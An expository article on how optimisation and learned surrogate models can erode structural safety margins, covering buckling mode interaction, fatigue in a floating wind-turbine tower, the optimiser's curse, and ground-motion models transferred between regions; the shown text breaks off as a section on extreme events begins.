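
∇m + Σ λ_i·∇g_i = 0, with λ_i ≥ 0 and λ_i·g_i = 0.

The multiplier λ_i is the rate at which the minimum mass would fall if the engineer relaxed check i slightly. It is zero for any check that the design passes with room to spare. A load outside the code has no g_i and therefore no multiplier, so strength against it has no value in the calculation. The design has such strength only where another check happens to require it.

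Optimisation removes strength beyond what the code requires, but the code's own safety factors remain because they are part of g_i. With a load factor of 1.35 and a material factor of 1.3, steel exactly at its limit under the codified load still has a margin of 1.755 against yielding.

### Coincident buckling modes

In 1974 J. M. T. Thompson, a British specialist in structural stability, warned that optimisation can make a structure very sensitive to small flaws in its shape, because an optimised structure tends to have several ways of buckling at nearly the same load.

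A square steel tube in compression can buckle in two ways. The whole tube can bow sideways (overall buckling), or its flat walls can ripple (local buckling). With a fixed amount of steel, a wider tube has thinner walls. Its overall buckling load rises with the square of the width, and its local buckling load falls with the fourth power. Making the tube 10% wider raises the first by 21% and lowers the second by 32%. The smaller load sets the tube's strength, so optimising the width for strength makes the two loads equal.

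This calculation assumes a perfectly straight tube. In a real tube, a slight bow puts extra compression on one wall. That wall ripples early and loses stiffness, which makes the tube bow further. *Cellular buckling in I-section struts* (2013) models this process in I-shaped members and finds a highly unstable collapse, in close agreement with published experiments. *Mode Interaction in Structures* discusses a column, first analysed by van der Neut, in which neither local buckling (rippling) nor overall buckling (bowing) is unstable by itself. Together, they make the column sensitive to imperfections at certain ratios of local to overall buckling load.

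Computer-generated shapes show the same tendency. According to *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025), designs for maximum stiffness or minimum stress often consist of slender members that tend to reach their buckling loads at the same time. Adding a buckling check does not prevent this, since *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) reports that the buckling loads of several modes converge during the search.

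The loss of strength can be large. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, analyse a column as a rigid bar on a flexible base. In what they call the naive optimum, the elastic buckling load and the crushing strength both equal the design load. Solving the simplest version of their equation for a column that leans by 5 millimetres per metre gives a real capacity of about 55% of the design load if the column's length is 20 times its width, and about 67% if its length is 10 times its width. For small imperfections, the loss grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection, so a flaw one eighth the size still causes a quarter of the loss.

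Several remedies exist. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) ignores buckling in individual thin bars during the search and suggests reinforcing them afterwards, which barely changes the volume of material. The 2025 study of trusses and frames reduced imperfection sensitivity by constraining how the structure behaves just after it buckles. When Kouhia and colleagues minimised cost and imperfection sensitivity together, the optimum always used the weakest permitted material, which led to a stockier column. Standard design-code formulas for columns allow for typical imperfections, so an optimiser that uses them avoids the naive optimum.

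Coincident modes also have causes other than optimisation. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* that thin-walled tubes such as wind-turbine towers have many nearly coincident buckling modes, and that their strength varies widely.

Thompson's warning was about flaws in shape, and only part of it applies to loads missing from a code. In both cases, optimisation fits the design closely to an idealised problem, which brings it near several limits at once and leaves little spare strength for anything the problem omitted. But the sharp loss of strength is specific to buckling. In a structure well below its buckling load, demand rises roughly in proportion to load. Fabricators can also measure imperfections and keep them within a tolerance, which isn't possible for a load missing from the code.

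### The FLOAT tower

In *FLOAT*, Ribeiro, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) redesigned the tower of the IEA 22 MW turbine, a public reference model that researchers use for comparison. The original tower came from an optimisation that had no fatigue limit and assumed a foundation fixed to the seabed. On a floating platform, that tower's natural frequency moves close to the rate at which the blades pass it. The calculated fatigue damage at its base over 25 years reaches 32.1, which means a life of about nine months.

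The new search minimised mass by varying the diameters and wall thicknesses of 30 tower sections. Its constraints covered fatigue, stress, buckling, natural frequency and manufacturable shapes. A full fatigue assessment takes 6,468 simulations of wind and waves, far too many to repeat at every step, so the search used a quick formula that rescales an already simulated tower's fatigue damage when its dimensions change. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the full simulations at the end of each of two cycles. Before the second cycle, they recalibrated the formula on the first redesign and lowered the damage limit from 1 to 0.9.

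| | Original tower | First redesign | Final redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (tonnes) | 1,574 | 2,899 | 2,656 |
| Damage at base: formula | – | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Damage at base: simulation | 32.1 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Damage at top: formula | – | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Damage at top: simulation | 3.47 | 1.277 | 0.932 |
| Global buckling utilisation at base | 0.943 | 0.327 | 0.344 |

The final tower meets its 25-year target, and fatigue was the constraint that set its dimensions. In *FLOATBench*, a dataset built from the three towers, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) describe the final tower's fatigue damage as essentially constant at about 0.9 over the full height.

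If damage is proportional to the cube of stress, 10% more stress raises the damage from 0.9 to about 1.2 (0.9 × 1.331) along the whole tower, and the calculated life falls from about 28 years to 21. Even in the section with the lowest simulated damage, about 0.78, the damage rises slightly above 1. A 3.6% increase in stress is enough to raise the damage from 0.9 to the limit of 1. The study's S-N curve has an exponent of 3 in one range and 5 in the other, so the cube is the milder assumption. With an exponent of 5, 10% more stress would raise the damage from 0.9 to about 1.45.

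Spreading damage evenly also makes it harder to predict where a crack will start. In the original tower, an inspector would look first near the base, but in the final one, all 30 sections are about equally likely to crack first. If each section had an independent 1% chance of cracking early, the chance of at least one early crack would be 26%. The real figure would be lower because the sections share the same weather and much the same steel.

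A 10% increase in stress is plausible because the analysis covers only normal operation with wind and waves aligned. It omits start-ups, shutdowns, faults and periods when the turbine is parked. The final simulations reused the same wind and wave conditions, so they could test the quick formula but not the choice of loads. The wind and wave statistics come from a published model and may not suit a particular site. Some of the omitted effects could help the tower. Changes in wind direction, for example, spread the damage around its circumference.

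The redesign is still far more durable than the original tower. With 10% more stress, the original would last about seven months instead of nine. The thick walls needed for fatigue also reduced global buckling utilisation at the base from 0.943 to 0.344, although the study kept the loads at the top of the tower fixed in that check. The final tower therefore has little reserve against extra fatigue loading but a good deal against a single extreme load. The original passed the checks in its own optimisation but failed badly under fatigue loading, which the optimisation had omitted.

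### The optimiser's curse

In the FLOAT study, a simple formula replaced the simulation during the search, and the first redesign failed because of the formula's errors. A learned surrogate introduces the same risk, and choosing the design with the best predicted performance increases it.

Suppose an engineer compares 100 designs whose true demand is exactly 1.0, as a fraction of capacity. The surrogate is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest of 100 such predictions lies on average 2.51 standard deviations below the true value:

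1 − 2.51 × 0.05 ≈ 0.875.

The engineer chooses this design and believes that it has 12.5% of its capacity to spare, when it has none. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. It grows with the number of candidates:

| Independent designs compared | Average predicted demand of the best-looking one | True demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
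| 10 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.76 | 1.0 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not require equal designs or normal errors. In terms of demand, let A be the design with the lowest predicted demand and B the one with the lowest true demand. A's true demand is at least as high as B's, and its predicted demand is no higher than B's, so the surrogate underestimates A's demand by at least as much as it underestimates B's. The underestimate for B averages zero, because the surrogate is unbiased and its errors did not affect the choice of B, so the underestimate for A must average zero or more.

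The effect is weaker in real searches for two reasons. First, candidates differ in quality, and the effect is strongest when they are all equally good. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised some of the original paper's numbers but confirmed that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out. Suppose the true demands of the 100 designs also have a standard deviation of 5%, around an average of 1.0. The best-looking design then has an average predicted demand of about 0.82 and a true demand of about 0.91, so half of the apparent gain is real. Second, a surrogate makes similar errors on similar designs, so a million small variations on one frame are equivalent to far fewer independent candidates.

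*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) distinguishes false optimism, how much a surrogate overestimates a design's performance, from regret, the true performance lost by choosing that design over the best candidate. With 100 identical designs, regret is zero because every choice is equally good, but the false optimism becomes dangerous if the engineer treats the 12.5% as real and trims the design further.

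Smith and Winkler propose treating each prediction as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' rule to pull it towards what the engineer expected beforehand. When designs and errors both vary by 5%, this moves the winning prediction from 0.82 to 0.91, which matches the winning design's true value on average. Ben-Haim objects that the engineer may not know the probabilities this requires, and proposes choosing the design that can tolerate the largest prediction error, relative to its typical error, and still pass. A design predicted at 0.90 with a typical error of 0.02 can tolerate five times that error before it exceeds 1. One predicted at 0.875 with a typical error of 0.05 can tolerate only two and a half times that error, so Ben-Haim's rule favours the first design even though its prediction is slightly worse.

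These calculations assume that errors are equally large everywhere. In practice, the search often moves towards unusual designs, for which the surrogate had little training data. The search itself causes this covariate shift, which can happen even at a familiar site. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme mathematical case in which an accurate, calibrated model predicts an outcome comparable to the best achievable, but the chosen action achieves nothing.

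*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) found a less extreme case in the design of power-electronics modules. The largest errors in ceramic stress occurred at the edges of the design space, where the search for low stresses had led. For the designs that appeared to have the lowest stress, the surrogate's predictions were too low by about a quarter. Some of the remaining error may come from the simulation, whose stress values changed by up to about 16% depending on how fine the mesh was.

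### Robust and reliability-based optimisation

Replacing the single codified load with a range of loads can preserve some of the spare strength that ordinary optimisation would remove. Robust optimisation requires g_i(d, q) ≤ 0 for every load q in a chosen set. Reliability-based optimisation gives the load a probability distribution and limits the probability that g_i exceeds zero.

Keeping some spare strength can take only a modest amount of extra material. In the FLOAT formula, offsetting 10% more stress at a fixed diameter takes about 13% more wall thickness. For the final tower, that is roughly 340 tonnes of steel, ignoring any change in the loads on a stiffer tower. Fatigue standards provide a similar margin through a design factor, which lowers the permitted damage for parts that are hard to inspect or whose failure would be serious. Under the cube law, a factor of 3 leaves a 44% margin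 on stress, compared with 3.6% at a damage of 0.9.

The main objection is that these methods cover only the variations someone has put into the set or the distribution. For example, *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) considers two imperfection shapes for ring-stiffened cylindrical shells, taken from the most critical buckling patterns of the initial design. Other shapes may become critical as the search changes the shell, and the study suggests that a finer analysis would update the imperfection shapes at each step. Including random imperfections is still worthwhile. *Optimization of Imperfection-Sensitive Structures* (1989) found that they significantly affected the optimal design of a column on an elastic foundation.

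Adding more load cases has similar strengths and limits. Optimisation sizes each member for its most severe case, which leaves some reserve strength in the others. That reserve helps against an unlisted load that resembles a listed one, but it may be in the wrong place for a different kind of load.

A learned optimiser can be very accurate for the loads it is given. In *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, Giacomini and Huerta (2025) use a neural network to propose a structural layout, which a physics-based algorithm then refines. The final designs came within 4% of the conventional optimum, even for loads and supports outside the training range, and took 53% fewer iterations on average. The refinement step corrects errors in the network's proposal, but it cannot add strength against a load that the engineer has not specified.

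Minimum-robustness rules depend less on a list of hazards. They may require a frame to resist a nominal sideways force, have continuous ties between floors and columns, or stay standing after losing one column. Such a rule can help against an explosion, a vehicle impact or a local construction error, even if the designer has not predicted which will occur. An optimiser still treats the rule as a constraint and provides no more than the tie strength it specifies. The protection therefore depends on how demanding the rule is, and a rule about losing a column does little for a tower that fails by fatigue.

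### Re-simulating the winning design

A full simulation of the chosen design checks the surrogate's prediction directly. In the FLOAT study, it showed that damage at the top of the first redesign was 1.277, not the predicted 1.000. Simulation was also cheap. The 6,468 simulations of the original tower took 12.6 hours on 250 rented cloud machines and cost about $47. The power-module study also added the re-simulated designs to the training data and searched again. Two rounds of this removed most of the surrogate's error at the designs that best balanced the competing objectives.

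Simulating only the final candidates can reveal a surrogate model's errors too late to find a good alternative. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aircraft wings. Its surrogate scores a wing in about a second, while the full airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours and returns no valid result for many unusual shapes. One method searched with the surrogate alone, then simulated the 32 best candidates. It ended with a valid design in four of ten runs at the normal load and five of ten at the high load. When the simulation results also guided the search for new wings, all ten runs succeeded at both loads. Using the results only to reorder existing candidates did not produce this improvement.

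At the normal load, the reliable method's valid designs were slightly less efficient on average, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 33.0 compared with 33.2. At low load, it succeeded in six runs out of ten and the other two methods in none. These success rates measure how often a search ends with a design that an engineer can verify, because a failed simulation does not prove that a wing is physically impossible.

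The optimiser's curse can return in a weaker form if the engineer simulates many finalists and picks the best result. Simulations with random wind or waves are noisy, so the lowest of 20 results is probably low partly by chance. Running the winner again with new random wind records gives a fairer estimate. These simulations don't reveal a missing load, because they apply the same list of loads as the search.

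### Comparing optimised and conventional frames

The most direct way to measure how much protection optimisation removes would be to design frames for the same sites with and without it, then subject each pair to loads outside the code. The FLOAT study does not provide this comparison, because its original tower had no fatigue check and so does not represent conventional offshore practice. Some designs by Jiang and colleagues' agent failed under earthquake loading, but this does not show how conventionally designed buildings would have performed under the same ground motions.

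Conventional frames would not necessarily do better. Their extra strength comes from rounding and repetition, and may not be where an unlisted load acts. A fair test would also compare frames of equal mass. Otherwise the conventional frame might do better only because it contains more steel, and an optimiser given the same amount might have used it more effectively.

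## Models trained in one region and used in another

Re-simulating a finished design under the same loads does not correct errors in those loads. Earthquake loads are prone to such errors because few sites have recorded strong shaking, so engineers predict it from recordings made elsewhere. They use a ground-motion model, either a formula or a learned model. Its usual inputs are the earthquake's magnitude, its distance from the site and the soil-stiffness measure V_S30. For the same three values, shaking can be strong in one region and weak in another, so a model trained in one and used in the other is subject to conditional shift.

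### Source, path and site effects

Earthquakes of equal magnitude differ in stress drop, the fall in stress on the fault as it slips. A higher stress drop produces more of the rapid shaking that determines peak acceleration. This is a source effect. The waves then lose energy on the way to the site, faster in some parts of the crust than in others, which is a path effect. Near the surface, soft layers amplify the waves at some periods, which is a site effect.

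These effects repeat from one earthquake to the next, as Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*. A fault system with a high average stress drop tends to produce stronger shaking than expected for the magnitudes of its earthquakes. Each site also has its own profile of wave speed against depth, which amplifies shaking in much the same way in every earthquake. V_S30 reduces that profile to a single number, so two sites with the same V_S30 can amplify shaking differently in every earthquake.

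### The ergodic assumption

Measuring a site's repeatable effects requires recordings of many earthquakes at that site. Few sites have them, so modellers traditionally pool recordings from similar tectonic settings around the world and fit one model to them all. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* (Anderson and Brune, 1999) examines the ergodic assumption behind this practice. A random process is ergodic if its distribution across space is the same as its distribution over time at a single point. The scatter in a pooled ground-motion model comes mainly from comparing many stations in a small number of well-recorded earthquakes. Hazard analysts then use it as the scatter of many future earthquakes at one site.

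For example, a survey of journeys to work in a large city on one morning might find that they take between 10 and 90 minutes. Applying that range to one person's journeys over a year would be an ergodic assumption. The range would be too wide for someone who lives beside the office and never takes 90 minutes, or for someone in a distant suburb who never takes 10.

Pooling data from different regions has an advantage, however. Lavrentiadis and colleagues point out that hazard in the San Francisco Bay Area often depends on earthquakes above magnitude 7 within 10 kilometres of a site, whereas most Californian recordings come from magnitudes 3 to 5 at 20 to 200 kilometres. A model fitted only to local recordings would have little data to constrain its predictions for large, nearby earthquakes.

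### Splitting the prediction error

Modellers work with the logarithm of the shaking, y, and divide the prediction error into three parts:

ln y = f(M, R, V_S30) + B + S + W

Here f is the model's prediction for magnitude M and distance R. The between-event term B is common to all stations in one earthquake, and is positive if that earthquake shook the whole region harder than expected. The between-site term S is common to all earthquakes at one station. W is whatever remains, including the effects of the particular path. If the three are independent, their variances add:

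σ² = τ² + φ_S2S² + φ_SS²

where τ, φ_S2S and φ_SS are the standard deviations of B, S and W.

The site term corrects the prediction for one place. A value of 0.4 multiplies every prediction there by about 1.5, whatever the earthquake. An ergodic model has no such term, so it treats the extra 50% as random variation that might not recur.

A few records give only a rough estimate of a station's site term, so the usual statistical method pulls the estimate towards zero. If φ_S2S and φ_SS are equal and the other terms are known, the estimate is n/(n + 1) times the model's average error at the station over n earthquakes. One record moves the prediction halfway to what the station recorded, and nine records move it 90% of the way. With no records, the estimated site term is zero, but φ_S2S remains as the uncertainty in its true value. Using the smaller scatter of a site-specific model without either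 a measured site term or this uncertainty will understate the hazard at some sites.

A large share of the error is repeatable. *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations* (Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki, 2026) fits a model to the response of oscillators with a natural period of 2 seconds in simulated earthquakes around Los Angeles. In the fitted model, sites account for about a quarter of the total variance and paths for about a fifth, all of which an ergodic model would treat as random.

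Studies of recorded earthquakes find a larger repeatable share. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) cites reductions of 60% to 70% in the random variance when a model includes local source, path and site terms. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) reports a standard deviation 30% to 35% smaller, equivalent to a 51% to 58% reduction in variance. The Los Angeles simulations may give a lower figure because they contain no repeatable differences between earthquake sources.

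### Same stiffness, different basin

Suppose two sites have the same V_S30, but one stands on 100 metres of sediment and the other on 5 kilometres. A model whose only site input is V_S30 must make the same prediction for both sites at the same magnitude and distance, as with Seattle and La Grande.

The size of the error depends on the mix of sites in the training data. Suppose deep sites amplify slow shaking three times as much as shallow ones, and 20% of the training sites are deep. A model fitted to the logarithm of the shaking predicts the average, 3^0.2, or about 1.25 times the shallow value. This prediction is 25% too high at a shallow site and 58% too low at a deep one. In a new region where 80% of sites are deep, the typical amplification is 3^0.8, or about 2.4, and the model's predictions are on average about half what they should be.

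More data from the first region would only make the estimate of 1.25 more precise, and a larger network would learn the same average. A test on other sites from that region would show no overall bias, because the errors at deep and shallow sites cancel out.

Recording basin depth may not solve the problem, because one depth may not describe a basin well enough. ASK14, the ergodic model that Zhao and colleagues started from, includes the depth to stiffer ground in its published form, but it still underestimated the simulated shaking near downtown Los Angeles. They attribute this to the difficulty of representing three-dimensional basin effects in an ergodic model. The model therefore substantially underestimated how many people would lose electricity in a magnitude-6.7 scenario on the Puente Hills fault.

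Another approach is to train a network to predict a whole map of shaking at once, so that it can learn how a basin's shape affects the shaking. The first, simpler neural networks failed to convince earthquake engineers, and Cotton, Esfahani and Lilienkamp (2024), in *Failures, successes and challenges of machine-learning-based engineering ground-motion models*, describe map prediction as one response. A map-based network can still learn only from basins for which it has data.

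### From Japan to Italy

In *Broadband Ground-Motion Synthesis by Conditioning Denoising Diffusion Models on Low-Frequency Waveforms*, Palgunadi, Dirmeier and colleagues (2026) tested their earlier model, HighFEM-1, on Italian data without retraining it. HighFEM-1 is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic ground motion in small steps. It was trained on Japanese recordings, and its inputs are a few numbers describing the earthquake, the distance and the site. The researchers compared the peaks of the generated motions with those in their Italian test set of about 19,500 recordings.

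The mean residual, log₁₀(observed/predicted), was −0.724 for peak ground acceleration and −0.613 for peak ground velocity, so predictions were typically about 5.3 times the observed acceleration and four times the observed velocity. The standard deviation for acceleration was 0.636, so dividing all the acceleration predictions by 5.3 would remove the average bias but leave a typical error of about a factor of four.

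Much of the gap reflects a real difference between the regions. At the same magnitude and distance, Japanese recordings have higher peak accelerations than Italian ones. For magnitudes 4.0 to 4.5, where both countries have many recordings, the Japanese peaks are more than ten times the Italian ones beyond about 100 kilometres. Conventional ground-motion models for the two countries show the same pattern, and Palgunadi and colleagues attribute it to differences in attenuation and stress drop.

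Covariate shift may explain part of the fivefold error. The Japanese data contain many earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 6, whereas most of the Italian ones are below magnitude 2, so HighFEM-1 also had to predict ground motion from earthquakes of unfamiliar size. The test does not separate this effect from that of conditional shift. A widely used global ground-motion model by Boore and colleagues also overpredicted the Italian recordings, though by less.

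The newer model, HighFEM-2, was trained on Italian recordings and did far better. Observed accelerations were on average only 10% above its predictions, and velocities 14% above. But HighFEM-2 also receives much more information, including the coordinates of the earthquake and the station, and a low-frequency version of the ground motion it has to predict. In this test, that version was filtered from the actual recording, so it already contained much of the earthquake's source, path and site effects. For the smallest earthquakes, it also contained much of the frequency range the model was supposed to generate.

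The recordings were also split at random into training and test data, so the training data could include other recordings from the same earthquakes and stations as the test data. Coordinates are useful in that situation because a network can associate a location with its local amplification, but they would be of little use in a country that the training data do not cover.

Palgunadi and colleagues also retrained the HighFEM-1 architecture on the Italian data with the same inputs as HighFEM-2. The two performed almost identically. For east–west shaking, the average bias in the response spectrum was 0.015 log units for the older architecture and 0.024 for the newer one. The new architecture therefore does not explain the improvement. The study does not report retraining the old model on Italian recordings with only its original inputs, which would be needed to separate the effect of the Italian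 data from that of the extra inputs.

### Errors carried over from a simulation

A future earthquake has no recording to filter, so the low-frequency input usually has to come from a physics-based simulation. Palgunadi and colleagues tried this with two simulations of the 2016 Amatrice earthquake at one Italian station, where the observed north–south acceleration peaked at 0.84 m/s². One simulation used a fault with smoothly varying strength and stress, and the other added irregularities, which radiate more high-frequency energy.

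| Input to HighFEM-2 | Peak of the input (m/s²) | Peak of the generated motion (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered recording | 0.027 | 0.76 |
| Simulation with a rough fault | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Simulation with a smooth fault | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The generated peak for the smooth fault was about an eighth of the correct value. The filtered recording was a much weaker input but led to nearly the right peak, so low input amplitude alone does not explain the failure. A likely cause is that HighFEM-2 was trained only on filtered recordings, in which the remaining frequencies have realistic strength. The smooth simulation covers frequencies up to about 10 hertz but has too little energy in the upper part of that range, and HighFEM-2 reproduced this deficit.

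Palgunadi and colleagues see an advantage in this behaviour, because an error in the simulation stays visible and a modeller can trace it. That helps only if someone has a recording for comparison. At a site without one, a smooth-looking simulation could produce a realistic waveform with a badly underestimated peak. The evidence comes from only two simulations of one earthquake, and Palgunadi and colleagues say routine use would require validation against many more.

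### The costs of predicting too much and too little

If an engineer designed a stiff building for five times the shaking it will experience, the client would pay for unnecessary walls and foundations or might abandon the project. A city that used a model with this error to rank its buildings for strengthening could spend its budget on the wrong ones. The Italian result does not imply a fivefold error in design loads, though, because the recordings come mostly from earthquakes too small to damage buildings.

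Underprediction makes a building less safe and is harder to notice than overprediction. A fivefold overestimate would probably make someone question the cost of the building, whereas an optimiser would respond to an underestimate by making the members thinner, which looks like a saving. An Italian model could well underpredict shaking in Japan, where earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance produce stronger shaking, although Palgunadi and colleagues did not test the transfer in that direction.

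A model that overpredicts on average can still underpredict at particular sites, so its average overprediction is not a dependable safety margin. If the residuals in the Japan-to-Italy test follow a normal distribution, about 13% of the Italian recordings were stronger than HighFEM-1 predicted.

Too much scatter also inflates risk estimates, even when the median is right. Zhao and colleagues gave the ergodic model for Los Angeles the same median shaking as their local model but kept its larger standard deviation. The estimated risk of power outages was up to twice as high as with the local model, because the wider scatter produced extreme shaking too often. The ergodic standard deviation was 0.693 in natural-log units, compared with 0.522 for the local model at new sites. Shaking two standard deviations above the median is thus 4.0 times the median in the ergodic model and 2.8 times in the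 local one.

### Cases where transfer worked

Some learned models have predicted new sites well. In *How well can we predict earthquake site response so far?*, Zhu, Cotton and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 1,580 recording sites in Japan. They compared its predictions at 145 other Japanese sites with those of one-dimensional ground response analysis, a physics calculation that models waves travelling straight up through flat layers of soil. The random forest's errors varied less from site to site, even though the physics calculation had a detailed profile of wave speed at each site.

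The random forest's inputs help explain this result. Besides V_S30, they included the roughness of the land surface, a peak frequency from the ratio of horizontal to vertical shaking, and the depth at which the shear-wave speed reaches 2.5 km/s. The added inputs describe features that V_S30 misses, including deep basins. However, all 145 test sites were in Japan, and the comparison covered shaking weak enough for the soil to behave linearly. Zhu, Cotton and colleagues left open whether the model transfers to other regions.

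Research on liquefaction provides evidence from a wider area. Liquefaction occurs when shaking raises the water pressure in loose, wet sand until the ground loses its strength. Sanger, Geyin and Maurer (2025), in *Mechanics-Informed Machine Learning for Geospatial Modeling of Soil Liquefaction*, trained models to reproduce the results of engineering calculations based on cone penetration tests, which push an instrumented cone into the ground. The models use only mapped properties such as groundwater depth, slope and distance to rivers. The global version was trained on about 37,000 cone tests, and a New Zealand version on 16,475 tests and more detailed national maps.

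Sanger and colleagues compared the two on 16,836 observations from three earthquakes near Christchurch. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if liquefaction appeared, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and predicting 50% everywhere gives 0.25. The models came in three versions, each based on a different index of liquefaction severity.

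| Index | Global model | New Zealand model |
|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| LPI_ISH | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| LSN | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Average of the three predictions | 0.146 | 0.140 |

The regional model was clearly better on one index, slightly worse on another and almost equal on the third. Sanger and colleagues suggest that training on data from more places can outweigh the benefit of specialising. But the comparison is weak evidence that a model can work without local data, because the global training set included cone tests from the Christchurch area.

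A better test of transfer used earthquakes in California, Puerto Rico and Turkey, in areas where the training set had no cone tests. The global models scored 0.128 to 0.180, compared with 0.393 for an established statistical model. This test was probably easier in one respect, because Sanger and colleagues drew many of the "no liquefaction" cases at random from the whole shaken area, much of which may have had little chance of liquefying. On 332 carefully documented cases from 25 earthquakes, where the "no liquefaction" cases were on susceptible ground close to the positive ones, the scores were 0.228 to 0.234, only slightly better than predicting 50% everywhere.

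These liquefaction models also have an easier task than HighFEM-1 had in Italy. They take the strength of shaking as an input, so regional differences in stress drop and attenuation do not affect them. They approximate a soil calculation that is much the same everywhere.

A third success depends even more on local information. Yilmaz, Cilgin and colleagues (2025), in *TimesNet-Gen*, trained a generator on Turkish recordings and used it in Southern California without changing its weights. They scored how well the generated motions reproduced the resonant frequencies of five stations and kept the stations distinct, with 1 as the ideal. The score was 0.93 in Turkey and 0.82 in California. The generator blends encoded versions of real recordings from the target station, and each Californian station had between 43 and 70 recordings. It therefore cannot be used at a site without recordings. It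 also has no input for magnitude or distance, so an engineer cannot use it to simulate a particular earthquake.

In all three cases, the models received some site-specific information, through measured site properties, the shaking itself or recordings from the station. HighFEM-1 received only a few numbers that mean different things in Japan and Italy.

### Retraining on regional recordings

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on recordings from the region where engineers will use it. This corrects average differences in source and path effects, but it needs a lot of data. HighFEM-2's dataset contains 195,138 recordings, and only three earthquakes in the full Italian catalogue exceed magnitude 6. Much of Central Asia, South America and Africa has too few instruments to collect a similar dataset. Palgunadi and colleagues cite uncertainties of a factor of two to three when modellers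 must borrow from distant regions.

Retraining on a smaller dataset also makes the model less reliable at predicting how shaking grows with magnitude, which it can learn better from worldwide data. Fitting a regional average also does not make up for missing variables. An Italian model that receives only V_S30 still cannot distinguish deep basins from shallow ones within Italy.

### Non-ergodic models

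A non-ergodic model keeps a global formula for the general effects of magnitude and distance, then adds local adjustments for source, path and site. Most recent versions estimate these adjustments with Gaussian process regression, which assumes that they are more similar the closer two places are. The site adjustment follows a station's data close to a well-recorded station, but far from any station it returns to zero and its uncertainty rises to the full variation between sites.

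For path effects, modellers often divide the map into cells and estimate a separate attenuation rate for each. The total effect is the sum

c₁·ΔR₁ + c₂·ΔR₂ + …

where cᵢ is the rate in cell i and ΔRᵢ is the length of the path through it. Two sites at the same distance from an earthquake can then receive different predictions because the waves crossed different rock.

Zhao and colleagues tested their Los Angeles model on sites and earthquakes absent from its training data. They trained it on 268 sites and 4,179 earthquake scenarios, then predicted the average shaking in other scenarios. Compared with the ergodic model, the error was 66% lower at the training sites and 52% lower at 67 new sites. With 400 training scenarios, the reductions were 58% and 46%. For individual ruptures, whose slip pattern cannot be known in advance, the model trained on all 4,179 scenarios improved on the ergodic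 model by 32% at new sites.

The result for 400 scenarios suggests that a non-ergodic model can be trained without thousands of earthquakes, but each simulated scenario provides shaking at many more sites than most real networks would record. The reference values were also simulated, so any error in the simulated geology would pass into the model. The new sites lay among the training sites, and the site adjustments had a correlation length of about 9 kilometres, so adjustments learned in Los Angeles provide almost no information about a site in another city. The method can be used in a new region if local recordings or trustworthy simulations are available there.

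### Correcting a site simulation with a few local recordings

An engineer with instruments at the site can correct a ground simulation using records from far fewer earthquakes. Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Seismic Site Response Prediction from Sparse Observations Using Finite-Element-Pretrained Latent Dynamics* for Lotung in northeastern Taiwan, where accelerometers had recorded earthquakes at the surface and at depths of 6, 11 and 17 metres. They used the motion at 17 metres to predict the other three.

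Zhu, Chen and Li ran a finite-element model of the soil column under 100 artificial ground motions. They used the results to train a neural network that summarises the soil's response in 14 variables, along with equations for how those variables change as the base shakes. They trained a second network to estimate the same variables from only the three instrumented levels. They then used recordings from eight earthquakes to adjust the coefficients of the equations, leaving both networks fixed. This restriction matters with so little data because it lets the recordings correct how the ground moves over time without changing the patterns of motion learned from the simulations.

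Three more earthquakes were used to choose the best version of the model, and another three were held back for the final test. On the test earthquakes, the corrected model had lower errors than the original simulation at every sensor and in both horizontal directions. It also removed much of the false shaking that the simulation kept producing after the main waves had passed. Accuracy was comparable when the starting finite-element model had less carefully chosen soil parameters, which is useful because engineers rarely know those parameters well.

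The method needs instruments below ground and several years of earthquake records, which few building projects have. Its predictions also require the complete motion at 17 metres and five initial readings from the sensors above, taken 0.05 seconds apart. For a future earthquake, a designer would have to assume the starting state of the ground and obtain the deep motion from another model. That motion already includes the effects of the source, the path and all the ground below 17 metres, so the Lotung correction cannot fix a ground-motion model that has the wrong attenuation or omits a deep basin.

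## Events more extreme than any in the training data

A model fitted to recordings from a region can still fail there, because engineers design for loads rarer than any that local instruments have measured. A 40-year record has only a 5.6% chance of containing a wind with a 700-year return period, and the strongest wind in such a record typically has a return period of about 58 years. Engineers must extrapolate to estimate rarer winds, whichever method they use.

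A single storm can greatly change estimates of extreme rainfall. In 2018, the American weather agency NOAA revised its Texas rainfall figures to include Hurricane Harvey. The revision raised the 24-hour rainfall with a 100-year return period around Houston by more than 3 inches (76 mm), to about the depth previously mapped for a 500-year storm (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*).

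### Fitting the tail of a distribution

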